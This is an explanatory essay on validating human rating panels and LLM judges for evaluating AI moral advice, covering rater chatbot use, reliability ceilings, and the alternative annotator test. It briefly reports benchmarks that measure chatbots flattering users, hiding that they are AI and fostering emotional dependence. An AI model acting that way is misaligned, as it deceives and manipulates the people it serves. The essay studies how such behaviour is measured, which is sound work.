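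Letters to an advice column have the same limitation, because the writer has already noticed a moral problem and described it. A system could give excellent advice about the hidden trust fund and still help someone draft a deceptive financial statement without detecting the deception. The ratings would be evidence of how it answers moral questions, but not of how it behaves in general.

Snoswell and colleagues also found that 52 of the papers (75%) compared models' verdicts with a reference standard, such as crowd or expert judgments. Only ten (15%) assessed whether a verdict was reasonable, meaning within acceptable moral bounds even if it differed from the reference. The researchers favour the second approach because reasonable people can disagree about what is right. For a panel, that could mean asking raters whether a thoughtful person could defend the advice, as well as whether they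 agree with it.

A single response may also not represent how the system usually answers. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers could change when the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" became "(A)" and "(B)". A rater who sees one answer can't know whether a trivial change to the prompt would have produced the opposite advice. Aharoni and colleagues kept GPT-4's first response to each prompt, and they recommend that later studies vary the prompt and collect several responses.

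### Raters who use AI

People who rate responses online can paste them into a chatbot and submit its scores as their own. The researcher then reports the results as human opinion, although some of the scores came from a chatbot.

Common quality checks don't prevent raters from using a chatbot. Aharoni and colleagues asked raters for the colours of the American flag, and Meincke and colleagues asked them to add 3 and 2. Both questions catch people who aren't reading, but a chatbot would answer them correctly. It would also detect a response that answers the wrong letter. Raters can meet a minimum time by waiting before they submit.

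Scores pasted from a model can make a panel look more reliable. Suppose ten raters judge all 40 responses in the hypothetical study, and some of them submit identical scores from the same model. Assume the model's scores match general human opinion as well as one ordinary rater's do. The measured reliability is what a researcher would calculate for comparing responses. The actual reliability is the share of variation in the panel's average that reflects what people in general think of the responses.

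| Raters who submit the model's scores | Measured reliability | Actual reliability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 3 of 10 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| 5 of 10 | 0.88 | 0.55 |

Identical scores count as agreement, so the panel passes the usual threshold of 0.80 only after three people have stopped rating for themselves. A good model might match average human opinion more closely than one person does, which would reduce the damage, but everyone who used it would still share its mistakes.

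The comparison between systems can suffer as well:

bias = share of raters who use the model × (model's preference for a system − people's preference)

If 30% of raters submit scores from a model that scores system A one point higher, and the other raters have no preference, system A gains 0.3 points. This equals the assumed effect of polish, and adding raters from the same source won't remove it.

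Models also use rating scales differently from people. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* reports that, across 60 situations, people's average ratings took 57 different values, while one version of ChatGPT used only nine and another 16. The models rated good and neutral actions more favourably than people did, and bad actions more harshly. An unusual number of identical score patterns is therefore a warning sign that raters used a model, though a careful person may also use only a few points on a seven-point scale.

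Raters' written explanations might also hint at AI use. In the rewriting study that Nature Asia describes, AI reduced the variation in the complexity of people's writing by 21% to 50%. *Writing with AI boosts trust-building efficiency* (2025) found that messages people wrote with AI help were longer and contained more complex words. These are differences between groups of texts, so they could suggest that some raters on a panel used AI, but not which ones. Excluding people for writing well would be unfair and would bias the panel.

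A more direct check is to have some people do the same task under supervision, without access to a chatbot, and compare their results with the online panel's. With 40 online raters and 20 supervised ones, the difference between the panels has a standard error of about 0.22 points, so the check would detect a bias of 0.3 points only about 28% of the time. To detect it 80% of the time, the researcher would need about 108 people in each panel.

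## Small human panels as the check on automated judges

Some researchers use a language model, which they call a judge, to score thousands of responses quickly and cheaply. A few people score a sample of the same responses, and if their scores match the judge's well, the researchers rely on the judge's scores for the rest. The human panel is there to test the judge, so a mistake in that test affects every response the judge scores.

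### Three panels

*Eudaimonia* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots flatter users, hide that they are AI or otherwise encourage emotional dependence. The main judge, Claude Opus 4.6, made 3,147 checks on each of 26 models, for a total of nearly 82,000 verdicts. For the human check, six members of the researchers' group worked in three pairs. Each pair labelled a different set of 30 responses, so 90 responses had two human labels each. Agreement corrected for chance (kappa) was 0.76 between the human raters and 0.71 between the judge and the human raters.

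Huang and colleagues conclude that the judge agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other, but their sample is small for that conclusion. The 95% confidence interval around the 0.76 is about 0.62 to 0.90, and the 0.71 has a margin of at least 0.11 either way. The judge's kappa was 0.43 with one annotator and 0.77 with that annotator's partner, who had labelled the same 30 responses.

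They ran a second study with 180 new responses, 20 for each of the nine rules in the benchmark. Kappa was 0.73 between people and 0.65 between the judge and people. The gap was widest for flattery, where two people agreed on 18 of the 20 responses (kappa 0.76) but the judge matched them in only 28 of 40 comparisons (0.44). Two other AI judges did worse, at 0.38 and 0.33. Twenty responses are too few to establish the size of the gap, but it is a reason to distrust the judge's verdicts on flattery, which was among the most common violations in the benchmark.

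Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, tested GPT-4o as a judge for VERA-MH, a safety test in which chatbots talk to simulated users who may be suicidal. Six clinicians, all employed by the company Spring Health, rated 90 conversations on five aspects of safety. Three clinicians rated each conversation, so each clinician rated 45 on average. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77 between clinicians and 0.81 between GPT-4o and the clinicians' consensus.

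The overall figure does not show how often a judge misses harmful cases, which are the errors that matter most. The consensus was "high potential for harm" in 106 cases, and the four AI judges the researchers tested identified between 77% and 85% of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest alpha with the consensus (0.82) but identified the fewest harmful cases, while GPT-5.2 identified the most with an alpha of 0.78.

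In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) compared people's and models' verdicts on 500 short moral questions, such as whether an excuse is reasonable. Three annotators from a pool of five judged each question. The three strongest models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, all since superseded) matched the human majority on 88.3% to 88.9% of the questions.

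| Study | People | Average load | People per item | Agreement between people | Agreement between model and people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, first check | 6 | 30 responses | 2 | Kappa 0.76 | Kappa 0.71, with individuals |
| Huang and colleagues, second check | 6 | 60 responses | 2 | Kappa 0.73 | Kappa 0.65, with individuals |
| Bentley and colleagues | 6 | 45 conversations | 3 | Alpha 0.77 | Alpha 0.81, with the consensus |
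| Machidon and colleagues | 5 | 300 questions | 3 | 88.1% per pair | 88.3–88.9%, with the majority |

### The ceiling that unreliable raters set

Even a perfect judge wouldn't match a panel's scores exactly, because those scores contain noise. Suppose each score, from the judge or the panel, is the sum of a true part and an independent error. For the panel, the true part is what people in general would think of the response.

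Independent errors don't affect the covariance between the two sets of scores, which comes entirely from the true parts. But a correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, and errors make those larger. Since reliability is the true part's share of the variance, the standard deviation of the scores is that of the true part divided by √reliability. This gives:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(judge's reliability × panel's reliability)

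The true correlation can't be more than 1, so the observed correlation can't be more than the square root.

In the hypothetical study, one rater's absolute scores have a reliability of 0.20 and the average of ten has 0.71. A perfect judge, with a reliability of 1, can therefore correlate at most 0.45 (√0.20) with one rater and 0.85 (√0.71) with the average of ten. The last column of the table replaces the perfect judge with one more ordinary rater.

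| Compared with | Perfect judge | One more human rater |
|---|---|---|
| One rater | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Average of 3 raters | 0.65 | 0.29 |
| Average of 10 raters | 0.85 | 0.38 |
| Average of 100 raters | 0.98 | 0.44 |

A judge whose scores have a correlation of 0.50 with the average of ten raters may look poor, but an ordinary person would manage only 0.38. Dividing 0.50 by the ceiling of 0.85 gives an estimated correlation of 0.59 with general opinion. (These ceilings assume that different people rate each response. If the same people rate everything, their severity can't affect a correlation, and the ceilings rise to 0.52 for one rater and 0.89 for ten.)

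*Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), a study of automated scoring for second-language speech, reports real figures for both columns. The average fluency score from 80 raters had a reliability of 0.979, and a single rater's score had a reliability of 0.371. The ceiling for a perfect judge is therefore 0.99. For one trained rater, the formula predicts √(0.371 × 0.979), or 0.60, and the measured figure was 0.62. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) also reports separate ceilings for any possible predictor and for a typical person.

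The formula fails if the judge and the raters make the same mistakes. If both overrate polished prose, that preference raises the correlation, and dividing by the ceiling inflates it further. Small samples also make the correlation imprecise. With 40 responses, an observed correlation of 0.60 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.36 to 0.77.

### Why a consensus is easier to match

Bentley and colleagues' 0.81 compares the judge with a consensus of clinicians, while their 0.77 compares individual clinicians with each other. The consensus removes some individual errors, so the higher figure does not show that the judge is more reliable than a clinician.

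Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them right, and each person independently gets it right 90% of the time. Two people then agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time, and the majority of three people is right 97.2% of the time. A judge as accurate as one person will match that majority in 0.9 × 0.972 + 0.1 × 0.028 = 88% of cases, so it appears six points better than a person although it is no more accurate. A judge that is right only 84% of the time, and so makes 60% more errors than a person, would match the majority as often as two people match each other.

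The fairer comparison in the VERA-MH study is between the judge and individual clinicians. The judge differed from a clinician in 232 of 1,350 comparisons, and clinicians differed from each other in 229 of 1,350. When Bentley and colleagues counted the judge as an extra rater, alpha was 0.76, almost the same as without it. Matching the clinicians is a good result for the judge, but it did not outperform them.

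Machidon and colleagues report 88.9% agreement with the majority for the best model and 88.1% agreement between pairs of people, but these figures also don't show whether the model was better or worse than a person. With two options per question, the 88.1% implies that all three annotators agreed on about 82% of the questions. If the model differed from the majority only on those questions, it agreed with individual annotators about 83% of the time. If it differed only on the questions that split the annotators, it agreed with them about 90% of the time.

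The kappas in that study, up to 0.857 for models and 0.755 for people, are even less comparable. The underlying percentages imply chance agreement of about 22% for the models and 51% for the people, probably because one calculation pooled the answer options from all five question types. If chance agreement for the models were also about 51%, the best model's kappa would be about 0.77.

### The alternative annotator test

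Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, set out a procedure that puts the judge and a person through the same comparison. They argue that kappa measures agreement within a group, when the researcher wants to know whether the judge could replace one of its members. Accuracy against a majority vote doesn't answer that either, because it has no natural pass mark. The procedure has five steps:

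1. Leave out one person, and measure how closely that person's score for each response matches the remaining people's scores.
2. Measure how closely the judge's score matches the same remaining scores.
3. Calculate how often the judge does at least as well as the person, and how often the person does at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both.
4. Test whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance, ε, for the money and effort the judge saves.
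5. Repeat this for every person, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

For example, suppose three raters give a response 2, 5 and 6, and the judge gives it 5. If we leave out the first rater, the judge's distance from the other two is √((0² + 1²)/2), or 0.71 points. The first rater's distance from them is √((3² + 4²)/2), or 3.54, so the judge is closer on this response. The judge will be farther away on some others, and the test depends on the overall balance across responses.

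Calderon and colleagues recommend at least three people and 50 to 100 responses. They suggest an allowance (ε) of 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts. In their experiments, nearly every model passed when ε was above 0.3 and nearly every model failed when it was below 0.05. If the judge is closer on 35 of 100 responses, the person is closer on 35, and they tie on 30, the standard error of the difference is about 0.08. This judge wins easily with an ε of 0.2 but does not win with 0.1. It is odd that the allowance is largest for experts. Replacing them saves the most money, but researchers often hire them because mistakes have serious consequences.

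A judge can also do well when the human scores are lopsided. In a set of news summaries, 89% of the human scores for factual consistency were 5 out of 5. The weakest judge by ordinary correlation, an open model called Mistral, came out best on this measure because it also gave mostly 5s. A researcher could make a judge look good by comparing it with careless annotators, so Calderon and colleagues tell researchers to publish the agreement between their annotators and to use a small ε when that agreement is low.

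The original test needs people who have each judged many of the same responses. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement, so it can be used with panels where each person reads only a few responses. It repeatedly draws a sample of responses with three human ratings each, replaces one rating per response with the judge's, and recalculates alpha. The judge passes if it is statistically clear that the replacement increases disagreement by no more than 10%. If alpha between people is 0.40, disagreement is 0.60, so alpha may fall by at most 0.06.

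Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 datasets. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations with the standard prompt, and in 95 with the best prompt for each. On Scruples, a dataset of moral judgments about everyday anecdotes, replacing one human label with Gemini 3.1 Pro's raised alpha from 0.38 to 0.45, while replacing it with a small Llama model's lowered alpha to 0.08. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when agreement between people is at least 0.2, because below 0.1 even random labels sometimes pass. The hypothetical study, with a reliability of 0.20 for one rater, would only just qualify.

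### The same verdict for different reasons

A judge can pass these tests and still reach its verdicts on grounds that people wouldn't choose. Machidon and colleagues asked annotators and models to select reasons as well as verdicts for three of their five types of question. Where people could select several moral principles, the researchers measured the overlap between two people's selections as the number of principles both selected divided by the number either selected. If one person selects harm and respect and another selects harm and honesty, the overlap is 1/3.

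| Reasons | Between people | Between the three strongest models | Between open models | Between people and models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principles behind "morally wrong" (overlap) | 0.420 | 0.687 | 0.566 | 0.350 |
| Principles at stake in an excuse (overlap) | 0.265 | 0.478 | 0.297 | 0.235 |
| Main problem with an excuse (agreement) | 0.632 | 0.767 | 0.522 | 0.537 |
| Why an expectation is fair or unfair (agreement) | 0.727 | 0.760 | 0.573 | 0.648 |

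Disagreement among people partly explains the low figures in the last column. Machidon and colleagues describe 0.235 as the strongest divergence between people and models, but people's overlap with each other on that question was only 0.265. The gap is wider for the main problem with an excuse (0.632 against 0.537).

People and models differed more clearly in the kinds of reason they chose. When judging an excuse, people most often marked it as irrelevant to the duty (37.9% of their choices), while the models most often called it morally wrong (57.0% for the strongest three and 55.8% for the open ones). In one example, someone who is supposed to pay cash at a toll booth replies, "No because I stole this car." All three annotators and every model rejected the excuse. Two of the annotators called it irrelevant, since a thief still owes the toll, but every model called it morally wrong.

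For excuses, people chose promise-keeping most often as the principle at stake (26.9%), and the models chose it much less. For ordinary wrongdoing, harm was the most common choice in all three groups, making up 41.3% of people's choices, 34.7% of the strongest models' and 37.7% of the open models'. The strongest models cited disrespect more often than people did (25.7% against 18.4%) and cited broken promises and dishonesty less often.

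On questions of fairness, people said "deserved" in 52.0% of cases and "not deserved" in 37.3%. For the strongest models, the figures were 44.0% and 46.0%. The open models were closer to people on "deserved", at 49.5%, but put 13.8% of cases under "other". All the annotators judged that someone who had sold a customer a nice truck deserved a good word from that customer, but none of the three strongest models did.

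These percentages cover all the questions, including those where the verdicts differed, so they don't measure how often a model reached the right verdict for an unusual reason. They also come from only five people, all with a broadly Central European background, and one or two annotators who tended to choose "irrelevant" could have shifted them. A model's stated reason may not be what produced its verdict. Still, a judge that treats every bad excuse as immoral could misjudge advice that depends on the difference between the two, even if its verdicts on a standard set of questions resemble human ones.

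### How large and varied the human sample must be

The recommended 100 or so responses are for one decision about one task. A judge that scores usefulness, honesty and compassion needs a separate check on each, because Huang and colleagues' judge matched people closely on invented personal details (kappa 0.95) but poorly on flattery. If the judge matches people 80% of the time, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points with 30 responses, 8 with 100 and 4 with 400. Leaving one rater out and comparing with the others requires at least three raters per response.

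A random sample contains too few rare failures to show how often the judge misses them. If 1% of responses are dangerous, a random sample of 100 will contain about one, so researchers have to add responses that are likely to be dangerous. Even the 106 harmful cases in Bentley and colleagues' study narrow the lowest detection rate only to between about 69% and 84%.

Detecting a judge's bias toward one system takes even more people. Suppose the judge in the hypothetical study scores system A 0.3 points too high relative to system B. Six people rating 15 pairs each, the same load as in Huang and colleagues' first check, would measure the difference in human ratings between the systems with a standard error of 0.24 points. They would detect the judge's bias only about a quarter of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 54 people rating five pairs each. At two ratings per pair,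 that is 540 ratings, more than the original budget of 400. The judge could still be worth using because it can score hundreds more scenarios, but scoring more of them won't reduce its bias.

Adding more AI judges is a poor substitute for people. Huang and colleagues found that three judges from different companies ranked the chatbots almost identically, with rank correlations of at least 0.96. This agreement supports the ranking, unless the judges share a bias. The judges differed much more on absolute rates. One flagged 79% of responses for trying to prolong the conversation, and another flagged 49%.

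The choice of raters can greatly change how well a judge appears to agree with humans. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge with two panels that had scored the same 1,600 summaries. The judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts' scores but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with five crowd workers' scores. Both panels' averages were reliable, so the ceiling formula would not have shown a researcher with only one panel that the other would give a different result.

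A judge can also pass against a whole panel but fail against a group within it. On the DICES-350 safety conversations, Omar and colleagues found that four models passed against the whole panel, but only one passed in all 13 groups by age, education, gender and race. The other three failed among Latinx raters. The panel should therefore resemble the people whose opinions the judge is supposed to represent, and include enough raters from each important group to test that group separately. Raters from one laboratory or company may have learned to read the scoring rules in the same way. Huang and colleagues revised their rules until the judge's verdicts matched their own reading, so agreement with members of their group is weaker evidence than agreement with outsiders would be.
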